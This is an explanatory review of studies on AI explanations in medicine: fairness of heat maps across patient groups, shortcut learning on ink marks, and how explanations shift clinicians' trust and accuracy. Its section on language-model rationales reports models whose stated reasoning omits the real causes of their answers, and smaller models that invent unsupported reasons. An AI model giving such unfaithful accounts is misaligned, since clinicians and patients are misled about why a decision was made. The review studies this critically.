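| Group | Photos | Grade 1 photos | Sensitivity | Map similarity | Map similarity, grade 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 53,960 | 5,787 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| White | 9,542 | 794 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| African descent | 5,097 | 747 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
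| Asian | 3,995 | 321 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Indian origin | 3,341 | 472 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Sensitivity differed by 23 points between groups, while map similarity differed by only 0.03 with either method. Djoumessi and Berens conclude that the network uses broadly similar parts of the retina in every group, even though it detects the disease much better in some groups than in others. Groups with higher sensitivity tended to have less typical maps, but with only five groups this pattern was not statistically significant.

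However, the two ranges are on different scales, so a difference of 0.03 in similarity is not necessarily small compared with 23 points of sensitivity. Splitting one group at random into two halves and comparing their average maps would give a useful baseline. A score of 0.89 between ethnic groups would look like a real difference if the halves scored 0.99, but like noise if they scored 0.90.

Similarity was lower for grade 1 than for grade 2, and Asian patients had the lowest scores at both grades. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that maps become more stable as lesions become easier to see. The number of photos may also affect the scores. The test set held about 15% of the photos, which is roughly 48 grade 1 photos from Asian patients and 870 from Latin American patients, before the researchers removed those the network had missed. An average of a few dozen maps is noisier than an average of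 several hundred, and noise lowers the similarity score. The grade 1 scores are consistent with this, since the largest group had the highest score and the smallest had the lowest.

Because the comparison used only correctly classified photos, it left out 46% of the diseased eyes of white patients and 23% of those of patients of Indian origin. Heat maps of wrong predictions may look quite different. *Achieving Fair Skin Lesion Detection through Skin Tone Normalization and Channel Pruning* (2025) shows one map for a correct prediction, which follows the outline of the skin lesion, and one for a wrong prediction, which does not. Two images are weak evidence, but they are a reason to include errors in any comparison between groups. The 16 by 16 maps may also be too coarse to show differences in which small lesions they highlight.

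### Ink marks and skin tone

Models can detect which group a patient belongs to from images that show no obvious sign of it. For example, *Reading Race* (2021) reported that models recognize patients' racial identity in medical images. A model could therefore rely on a shortcut for one group but not for another.

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, found an example in dermatology. They studied OpenFlamingo, a small open model that takes images and text and answers in words, and asked it whether skin lesions were malignant. Their method ranks the visual concepts that influence the answer:

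1. A second model scores how well each photo matches each of about 20,000 words.
2. For each word, the researchers find a direction in OpenFlamingo's internal activity that tracks those scores.
3. They calculate how a shift in that direction would change the probability of the answer "malignant".

Two of the concepts that raised the probability of malignancy were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin). The photos that best matched these concepts actually showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists often mark suspicious lesions with ink before a biopsy, so ink predicts malignancy.

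Janizek and colleagues compared patients with light skin (types I and II on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale) and dark skin (types V and VI). When the prompt contained only the question, ink concepts raised the predicted probability of malignancy for both groups. When the prompt also included solved examples, they raised it only for patients with dark skin. The researchers confirmed this by drawing colored dots on AI-generated images of skin. They suggest that ink may have been more common in the examples for some skin tones than for others.

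The examples made the model more accurate for dark skin and less accurate for light skin. Someone auditing only accuracy would conclude that the examples had helped patients with dark skin, even though the model still responded to ink on their skin. A faithful heat map would highlight the ink on dark skin and ignore it on light skin. A measure that rewards similar maps for both groups would wrongly penalize this difference.

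This is good evidence that a shortcut can depend on both the prompt and the patient group, but the size of the effect may differ in other models. The method needs access to a model's internal calculations, so Janizek and colleagues could not apply it to commercial models. It was also unreliable for concepts about position, such as left and right. Heat maps show these well but are weaker at showing diffuse concepts. For example, a larger version of OpenFlamingo gave lower probabilities of malignancy on images of a face, neck or scalp than on images of plain skin.

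### Changing only the skin around a lesion

In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) tested how the color of the surrounding skin affects a melanoma classifier. They trained it on 1,548 photos from a public collection in which most patients have light skin. They then replaced the skin around each of 150 lesions with six synthetic tones covering the Fitzpatrick scale, changing the lesion itself as little as possible.

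The classifier's answer flipped in 19.8% of the combinations. For one harmless lesion, a darker background raised the predicted probability of melanoma from 0.46 to 0.90. The heat maps also changed, with an average similarity of 0.720 (1 means identical) between the maps before and after a switch to dark skin. After Attia and Mukherjee retrained the classifier on photos with altered backgrounds, the flips fell to 5.4% and the similarity rose to 0.842.

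Skin tone probably doesn't explain all the flips. The software outlined the lesions using the classifier's own heat maps, and the overlap between these outlines and dermatologists' outlines was only 0.42 out of 1, so the new background may have covered parts of some lesions. Retraining with random backgrounds that didn't imitate human skin tones worked about as well as retraining with realistic ones, which suggests the classifier was sensitive to any unusual background.

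The changes in the heat maps are even harder to interpret, because a faithful map should often change when the prediction does. The maps were also unstable even when skin tone stayed the same. In a separate test on 3,000 photos, noise too faint to see reduced the average similarity to 0.758, and the maps of 24.8% of the photos fell below the researchers' threshold for stability. The two tests used different photos and slightly different heat map methods, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but much of the drop to 0.720 could be ordinary instability.

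Synthetic backgrounds cannot show whether real patients with dark skin get worse heat maps. Attia and Mukherjee tried to sort their real photos by skin tone automatically, but they dropped that comparison because the software confused dark skin with shadows, hair and dark lesions. Another test covered the classifier's predictions, but not its explanations, on 100 photos of patients with darker skin from another archive. Its accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 84.8% on its usual test set.

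### Why a fluent rationale can be wrong about the model

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. If a clinician asks why the model called a lesion malignant, it produces a likely answer. Dermatology texts often give irregular borders and uneven color as reasons for suspecting melanoma, so the model will probably give those reasons too. This process doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons match the calculations that led to the diagnosis.

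Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. They use that reasoning as input, so it can affect the answer, but the answer may still depend mostly on something else. One test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) summarizes two earlier studies of this problem. Turpin and colleagues found that models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the feature that had influenced them. Lanham and colleagues found that the faithfulness of written reasoning varied by task and was often lower in larger models.

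The ink marks show how this could produce a fidelity gap. Suppose a model's written rationale for a malignant diagnosis cites the lesion's irregular border, whatever the patient's skin tone. If ink also affects the diagnosis, but only for patients with dark skin, the rationale omits a real cause for those patients alone, even if its wording is identical for both groups. This case is hypothetical because Janizek and colleagues did not ask their model for reasons, but researchers could test it by removing the ink and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

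A language model can also describe another model's prediction, for example by turning a SHAP list into sentences. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked whether such texts stated each input's value, direction and rank correctly. They found 19 differences in faithfulness between social groups, but none in the two most faithful language models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. Those two handled the cases that smaller models struggled with. This is encouraging, but putting a list into prose is easier for a model than explaining its own diagnosis.

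The smaller models sometimes wrote text that followed their prior expectations instead of the list. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support a negative decision, they sometimes invented a reason. For example, one told employees with outside job offers that they had "had limited external offers". None of the decisions were medical, but the same mistakes could happen with a sepsis score. A language model that associates raised white cell counts with infection might write that the count on the sample Sepsis ImmunoScore screen increased the risk, when the screen listed it as lowering the risk. A clinician would probably find the mistake more believable than the correct description.

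### Rationales when only the patient's group changes

Veldanda tested whether language models justify the same decision differently for different people. The study used 80 scenarios, 20 of them about medical triage and the rest about hiring, credit and legal decisions. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a name or description indicating gender, race, age, religion or a combination of these. The prompt stated the decision, and five language models had to explain it, which gave 400 pairs of explanations.

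The main result is that the explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including length, tone, hedging and reading level. This is much weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it sounds, because Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference within each pair was typically greater than zero. Any change in a prompt tends to change the wording of the response, so the differences would be significant even if the models treated all groups alike. A proper baseline would replace one name with another from the same group, such as one white man's name with another's, and measure how much the explanation changes.

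The signed differences are more informative because random changes in wording tend to cancel out. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in number of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities minus white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older minus younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
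| Muslims minus Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |

Veldanda found no significant difference by race or age on any of the five signed measures. Women received longer explanations with more reasons, and Muslims received fewer reasons than Christians. Of the 25 signed comparisons, 4 were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The pairs were not fully independent, because all five language models responded to the same scenarios. The comparison by religion used only eight scenarios, only one of which was medical.

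The signed results combine all four subjects, so they do not show what happens in medicine alone. Only seven of the medical scenarios varied race, and only five varied gender. The most worrying medical result concerns one language model, Qwen3 32B, whose two explanations differed in length by an average of 115 words in the medical scenarios. Across all subjects, it sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another in the same situation. A clinician who received the short version would have little to check, whichever group the patient belonged to.

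The study does not measure faithfulness, because the prompt supplied the decision and the language models had made no prediction of their own to explain. Veldanda compared each explanation with the same model's justification of the opposite decision, reasoning that a meaningful explanation should change with the decision. The paper acknowledges that this is only a rough indicator. If a model gave equally generic explanations to everyone, the measure would show no gap between groups.

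### SkinGPT-4 and skin tone

*Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (Nijjer, Bui and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the written output of SkinGPT-4 on real patient photos. SkinGPT-4 takes a photo of a skin condition and writes a diagnosis, a description and possible treatments. Board-certified dermatologists rated its output for 300 cases of common conditions, such as eczema and psoriasis.

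Ratings were lower for the darkest skin than for the lightest, by 0.10 for both diagnostic accuracy and how informative the text was, 0.11 for its usefulness to physicians and 0.15 for its usefulness to patients. If these are differences in the share of satisfactory responses, as the paper's definition of accuracy implies, a gap of 0.10 means ten more unsatisfactory responses per hundred patients with the darkest skin than per hundred with the lightest.

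That would matter clinically, but the sample is too small to establish it. Nijjer and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the 300 cases were spread evenly over the six skin types, there were 50 of each, and the margin of error for a difference between two types would be roughly 16 to 20 points, which is larger than any of the four gaps. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take about 300 to 400 cases of each skin type. The paper also mentions one dermatologist rater in some places and three in others, and it reports no measure of agreement between raters.

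The largest gap was in usefulness to patients, but dermatologists gave that rating, and patients may judge the text differently. Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations should be equally easy for all groups to understand and act on, and note that no existing metric measures this.

The ratings covered whether the text was correct and useful, not whether it described how SkinGPT-4 reached its diagnosis. In some cases, the diagnosis was right but the description didn't match the photo. In one case, the text described a large pink bruise on the knee from a fall or injury, which the photo did not show. Nijjer and colleagues report a 17.8% rate of errors about anatomy or physical features, but only for all patients together, so it is unclear whether such errors were more common for patients with dark skin.

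## How explanations change clinicians' trust and accuracy

Researchers who test explanations on clinicians usually measure one or more of four outcomes:

- **Stated trust** is how much clinicians say they trust the AI, usually on a rating scale.
- **Confidence** is how sure they are of their own final diagnosis.
- **Agreement** is the share of cases in which their final answer matches the AI's.
- **Accuracy** is the share of cases in which their final answer is correct.

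Trust and confidence are attitudes, and agreement is a behavior, but all three can change without a change in accuracy. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no predictions for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, doctors follow 64 of the 80 correct predictions and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. They agree with the AI about 72 patients and are right about 76 (the 64 correct predictions they follow plus the 12 wrong ones they reject). With explanations, they follow 72 of the correct predictions and 16 of the wrong ones. Agreement rises from 72 to 88 patients, but the doctors are still right about 76 (72 plus 4).

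For yes-or-no diagnoses, the general rule is

change in accuracy = change in agreement − 2 × e × change in agreement with wrong predictions

where e is the AI's error rate. In the example, agreement with wrong predictions rises from 40% to 80%, so accuracy changes by 16 − 2 × 0.2 × 40 = 0 points. An explanation that makes clinicians more agreeable helps patients only if most of the extra agreement is with correct predictions.

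### Two reviews with encouraging counts

Ud Din and colleagues counted how many studies found that explanations of medical images had a positive effect on clinicians. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. This doesn't necessarily mean that explanations improve decisions about two-thirds of the time.

But the baseline in these studies could be either AI without an explanation or no AI at all. For example, in one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the researchers added a heat map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the heat map's 0.8 points were not statistically significant. When neurosurgeons changed their decisions because of the heat map, 31% of the changes were wrong.

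Most of the studies were also small, with 33 of the 51 involving ten or fewer clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, and they describe effects on diagnosis for three of those, including the neurosurgeon study. In the second, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. Their trust did not change, but their accuracy fell. In the third, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM heat maps for chest X-rays during their normal work, and did not change their diagnoses. None of the three is evidence that heat maps make doctors more accurate.

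Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, looked only at trust. They found ten studies, published by March 2023, that tested explanations on practicing clinicians. Trust rose in five, did not change in three and varied in two.

The evidence behind the five increases is weaker than the count suggests. The largest study surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that they were more inclined to trust AI when they perceived its results as more explainable. This association between two opinions doesn't show that adding an explanation would raise trust. In another study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people can misjudge what changed their minds. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

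The two studies with varied results are more informative because they examined what clinicians did with the explanations. Physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs often skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complex or slow to read. Others misunderstood them or read them only to confirm what they already thought. In the follow-up study of 41 practitioners, similar cases and counterfactuals were easier to understand than other explanations, but they did not make the AI seem more competent. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations tend to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones can lower it.

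### AI with an explanation against AI alone

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to compare the same AI advice with and without the explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting such comparisons. It reviews 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Explanations were a factor in 19 of these studies, and 13 of those measured performance.

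| Effect of explanations | Performance (13 studies) | Trust and similar attitudes (10 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 5 | 4 |
| No effect | 6 | 3 |
| Decrease | 2 | 3 |

These results are much less favorable than the 23 of 34 in the imaging review. Some of the 13 studies probably don't isolate the effect of the explanation. At least one of the five increases seems to come from a study that compared two kinds of explanation with each other. The review also defined explanation broadly, to include anything described in a study as explaining, supporting or clarifying the AI's decisions.

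A decrease in trust can be a good result. In two of the studies, trust fell when the explanation accompanied incorrect advice.

In 12 of the 45 studies, there was no working AI, and the researchers controlled the advice themselves. This let them decide precisely what clinicians saw, but it meant there was no model for the explanations to match. These studies can therefore test how clinicians respond to a display, but not whether they do better when an explanation is faithful to the model.

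### Melanoma: more trust, similar accuracy

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photos. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation.

The explanation named features that dermatologists recognize, such as thick branching lines, and outlined them on the photo. The explanation is unusually close to how the model works, because the AI first detects these features and then diagnoses melanoma if at least two of them suggest melanoma.

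| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Mean confidence score | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Mean trust score (out of 10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The AI's diagnosis clearly improved accuracy, but the further 0.9 points with the explanation could easily be due to chance. The increases in trust, confidence and overall agreement were statistically significant. The formula above suggests why accuracy barely changed with the explanation. The AI was correct on 81% of its test images, so its error rate was 0.19 and the expected change in accuracy is 2.4 − 2 × 0.19 × 4.8, or about 0.6 points. Clinicians followed more correct diagnoses, but they also followed more wrong ones, which cancelled much of the benefit. This is only a rough account,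 since the rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not itself significant.

Chanda and colleagues report that confidence rose by 12% and trust by 18%. These figures overstate the effects, because the mean scores each rose by only about a quarter of a point, or 3.5%. The difference probably comes from averaging the percentage change for each image. In such an average, a rise in trust from 2 to 4 counts as 100%, but a drop from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%.

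These small increases may not be entirely due to the explanation. Every clinician saw it in the last phase, after practicing on the same images, and the screen in that phase also showed how certain the AI was.

Trust depended far more on whether the AI agreed with the clinician. The mean trust score was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they did not. Clinicians also gave slightly higher trust scores when the AI's reasons overlapped with their own, but only for melanomas. If clinicians trust the AI mainly when it confirms their view, a high trust score is weak evidence that they can recognize its mistakes.

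### Ultrasound: large differences between clinicians

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar three-stage experiment, in which nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, 65 in each stage. Clinics normally rely on measurements instead. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images, on the principle that a fetus that looks like other 30-week fetuses is probably 30 weeks old.

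The average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, but ten clinicians are too few to rule out an important effect. Based on the published averages and the kind of test the researchers used, explanations could have reduced the error by up to about 7 days or increased it by up to about 4. The test treated the two stages as if different people had taken part. Comparing each clinician's errors between the two stages would probably have given a more precise answer.

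The study measured reliance by how far clinicians moved toward the model's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A sonographer who first estimates 28 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 30 and settles on 29 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.65 with the model's estimate alone and 0.71 with explanations, which is not a significant difference. Clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly but significantly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, although this could be chance.

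Individual reactions varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterward, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. Some participants became less accurate with explanations, and neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit.

The participants who called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, so they seemed to know afterward whether the explanations had helped. This may not hold generally, since Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which experts who found explanations useful performed worse. A hospital therefore can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out which staff the explanations help.

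Nicolson and colleagues also introduced a measure of appropriate reliance based on whether the model or the clinician was closer to the truth. If a clinician's first estimate is off by 20 days and the model's by 5, relying on the model is appropriate, but if the errors are reversed, it is overreliance. By this measure, clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. More of the remaining cases were underreliance than overreliance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. For this task, an explanation that persuaded clinicians to follow the model would have improved accuracy, whether or not it was faithful.

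### Written explanations from a language model

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more positive results. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. Each of the other three saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

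| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The figures for the five diagnoses refer to the first one on the list. The last two columns cover cases where the diagnosis and its explanation were both correct or both wrong.

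Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. However, asking GPT-4 for a step-by-step argument also changed its diagnoses, and it diagnosed one more of the 20 patients correctly. This improvement could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points. A fairer test of the explanations would have used the same diagnoses in all three groups and changed only the text around them.

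When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, the step-by-step format still did better. When they included only patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. Accuracy was 89.6% with the short answer, 95.8% with the five diagnoses and 94.0% with the step-by-step argument. This second analysis leaves out the patients for whom the format might matter most, so it doesn't disprove a benefit, but it makes the headline 12.2-point difference a poor estimate of what an explanation adds.

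Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognize when the AI is wrong. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with the short answer (30.6%). The AI also made mistakes about different patients in each of the three formats, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others.

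The radiologists rated all three kinds of advice as about equally helpful. The step-by-step argument could help even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, because a radiologist can still notice when its description of a scan is wrong.

### Boxes and comparison images on chest X-rays

RSNA, a society of radiologists, published an experiment in 2024 that tested whether the kind of explanation matters. The 220 participants, 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. A simulated AI gave correct advice for six X-rays and incorrect advice for two. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either a box around the suspicious area or a typical example of the disease for comparison.

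| Explanation | Accuracy, correct advice | Accuracy, incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Doctors were clearly more accurate with boxes than with examples when the AI's advice was correct. When it was incorrect, they were 2.5 percentage points less accurate with boxes. This difference was not significant, but each doctor saw only two such cases, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. Because the advice was correct in six of the eight cases, overall accuracy works out at 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples. The advantage of boxes would shrink if the AI were wrong more often.

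Doctors also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. But they did not rate that advice as significantly more useful, and they were no more confident in their diagnoses, so asking them which explanation they trusted would have missed the change in their behavior. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation is better than none. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples, so the boxes were probably more accurate than the heat maps that software produces.

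### Experiments with only correct advice

If all the advice in an experiment is correct, a participant who blindly follows it gets a perfect score. Anything that increases agreement with the advice then also increases accuracy, so the experiment can't distinguish overreliance from good judgment.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube and colleagues, 2023), 223 physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays with correct advice, either with or without marks showing where the problem was. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the marks significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians (p = 0.042) but not that of radiologists (p = 0.12). Neither group became more confident. The marks may have helped the non-radiologists see the disease, or just persuaded them to accept the advice. Testing incorrect advice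 as well could have distinguished between these possibilities, and its absence limits what hospitals can learn from the experiment.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had the same limitation. In this study, 121 telehealth providers viewed photos of sore throats. For the first four patients, they also saw the Centor score, a standard checklist that estimates the chance of strep throat. For the other four, they saw a mock AI diagnosis with one of three displays: the AI's accuracy statistics, a chart of contributing features, or similar cases.

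With the AI, providers identified 60–62% of strep cases, compared with 10% with the Centor score. This improvement is partly due to how the advice was presented. The AI's advice was either "positive" or "negative", while the Centor score gave a chance of only 11–17% even for patients who had strep, which providers could reasonably read as negative. No providers saw the AI's diagnosis without supporting information, so the experiment can't be used to measure what the supporting information contributed.

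Trust and agreement can move in opposite directions, as this study clearly shows. Providers agreed with the Centor score in 42% of cases and with the AI in 63–76%, depending on the display. But they reported less trust in the AI than in the Centor score when they saw accuracy statistics or the feature chart. With those two displays, they also ordered more confirmatory tests for patients without strep (45% and 51%, compared with 30% with the Centor score). They seem to have accepted the AI's answer while remaining wary of acting on it. Readers could have wrongly concluded that providers trusted the AI if the study had measured only agreement, or that they ignored it if the study had measured only trust.

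### Who benefits: experts or beginners?

Studies differ on whether AI advice in general helps experts or non-experts more. Jackson and colleagues found that it helped both groups about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six and experts more in two. Experts were more skeptical than non-experts in four of the five studies that compared their attitudes.

The experiments differ on which clinicians benefit from explanations. The marks on chest X-rays significantly helped only non-radiologists. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians with more experience examining magnified skin photos gained slightly more from the explanation. Those who rarely examined such photos were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw the explanation.

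One possible reason is that the explanations required different knowledge. A mark on an X-ray points a doctor to something they might have overlooked and requires no special vocabulary. A phrase such as "polymorphous vessels" is useful to a dermatologist who knows what these look like but may distract a beginner. Chanda and colleagues also suggest that familiarity with the terms matters. But the evidence is weak, since the correlation with experience in their study was only 0.2. The result for the X-ray marks was significant in one group but not in another, which does not prove that the groups differ.

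The effect of an explanation can also depend on both the doctor's expertise and the AI's reported confidence. In the comparison of boxes and typical examples, boxes helped radiologists more than examples did only when the AI reported low confidence, and helped other doctors more only when it reported high confidence. Radiologists may use a box to check a doubtful finding for themselves, while other doctors may need to see high confidence before they act on it. The experiment didn't test these reasons, and its results would need to be replicated before anyone designed a product around them.

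### When clinicians want an explanation

Clinicians mostly ask for an explanation when they disagree with the AI. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025), a review, cites two studies that found explanations more important when the AI's answer might differ from the clinician's. It also quotes a physician who felt comfortable with a psychiatric tool because its recommendations were never surprising. However, a tool that never surprises clinicians gives them few chances to correct their own mistakes.

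The HIV clinicians whom Wu and colleagues interviewed compared the model with their own way of judging risk. They looked first for viral load and the count of CD4 immune cells, the two numbers they normally use. Many also expected the model to consider housing, money and family support. Some wanted to see each factor's exact share of the risk, but the clinician who would open an explanation only after disagreeing with the prediction had little interest in that detail. Some participants thought a risk estimate alone added little, because they could already tell who was at risk and needed help deciding what to do.

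Psychologists at a Danish online clinic, interviewed for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, liked explanations that resembled their own reasoning. The AI tool in the study suggested which treatment program suited a patient. It listed the patient's answers that counted for and against each option, summarized them in the style of familiar questionnaires, and showed uncertainty as a shape that was wider when the prediction was less certain. The psychologists were willing to rely on the tool only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, and only if it had safeguards such as flagging suicide risk.

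Agreement also affected how radiologists reacted in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of tools that assess how far a cancer has spread. One display let them check the individual lesions the AI had found. Their confidence in the AI rose when the display matched what they saw and fell when it exposed an error, which is the effect an explanation should have. But the display did not show how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage, so radiologists could miss an error in that step. They most trusted another display, which followed clinical reasoning but took more mental effort to use.

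These interviews suggest a reason why explanations have had little effect on average accuracy. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians disagreed with the AI's diagnosis in 23% of cases before they saw explanations. If they had consulted explanations only in those cases, and explanations had corrected one in ten of the answers they would otherwise have got wrong, accuracy would have risen by at most 2.3 percentage points. An experiment of that size could easily miss such a small improvement. Most experiments show an explanation with every prediction, including predictions that clinicians already accept. Experiments could instead let clinicians open explanations when they want them, which is closer to how they say they would use them, and record when they do.

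## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong or biased advice

Regulatory guidance has suggested that explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, because clinicians would notice when a model relied on the wrong things. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They gave clinicians heat maps, which barely helped even though the researchers thought they made the model's bias obvious.

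### A model that diagnosed old age as pneumonia

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They worked through online cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. For each patient, they reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, lab results and chest X-ray, then judged separately how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

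According to The Hospitalist, clinicians reviewed the first two cases without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one.

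The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that researchers trained to predict age and presented to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

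| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Each group gave about 2,000 answers after seeing biased predictions. If all the answers were independent, each change in the table would have a margin of error of roughly 2.5 to 3 points, but the real margins may be wider because each clinician gave many answers. The harm from biased predictions is much too large to be chance. The heat maps recovered 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant and has a margin of error of about 3 points by the same calculation. The heat maps may therefore have prevented nearly half of the loss or none of it.

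The point estimates slightly favor heat maps. If they are right, predictions without heat maps would do more harm than good once the model was biased for roughly 20% of patients, and adding heat maps would raise that threshold to 33%. That improvement would be worthwhile, but far less protection than regulators hoped for.

Without heat maps, most of the loss came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to stop this. In an example the University of Michigan published, the heat map highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient who did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway.

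### Why obvious heat maps failed

Jabbour had expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model and stop relying on it. She suggests that the difficulty is in understanding what an explanation is meant to show. A bright patch over the collarbone means the pixels there raised the model's score, but a clinician who has never used a heat map might take it for a rough pointer or a display fault. The participants were also younger-than-average clinicians who make treatment decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the maps better.

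A later experiment that did not include explanations gives some evidence about training and unfamiliarity. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians similar cases and found that wrong predictions cut the accuracy of their treatment decisions from 62% to 50%.

| Group | Clinicians | Fall in accuracy (points) |
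|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 66 | 18 |
| Physicians | 191 | 10 |
| Had never used a decision support tool in practice | 181 | 12 |
| Had used one | 78 | 9 |

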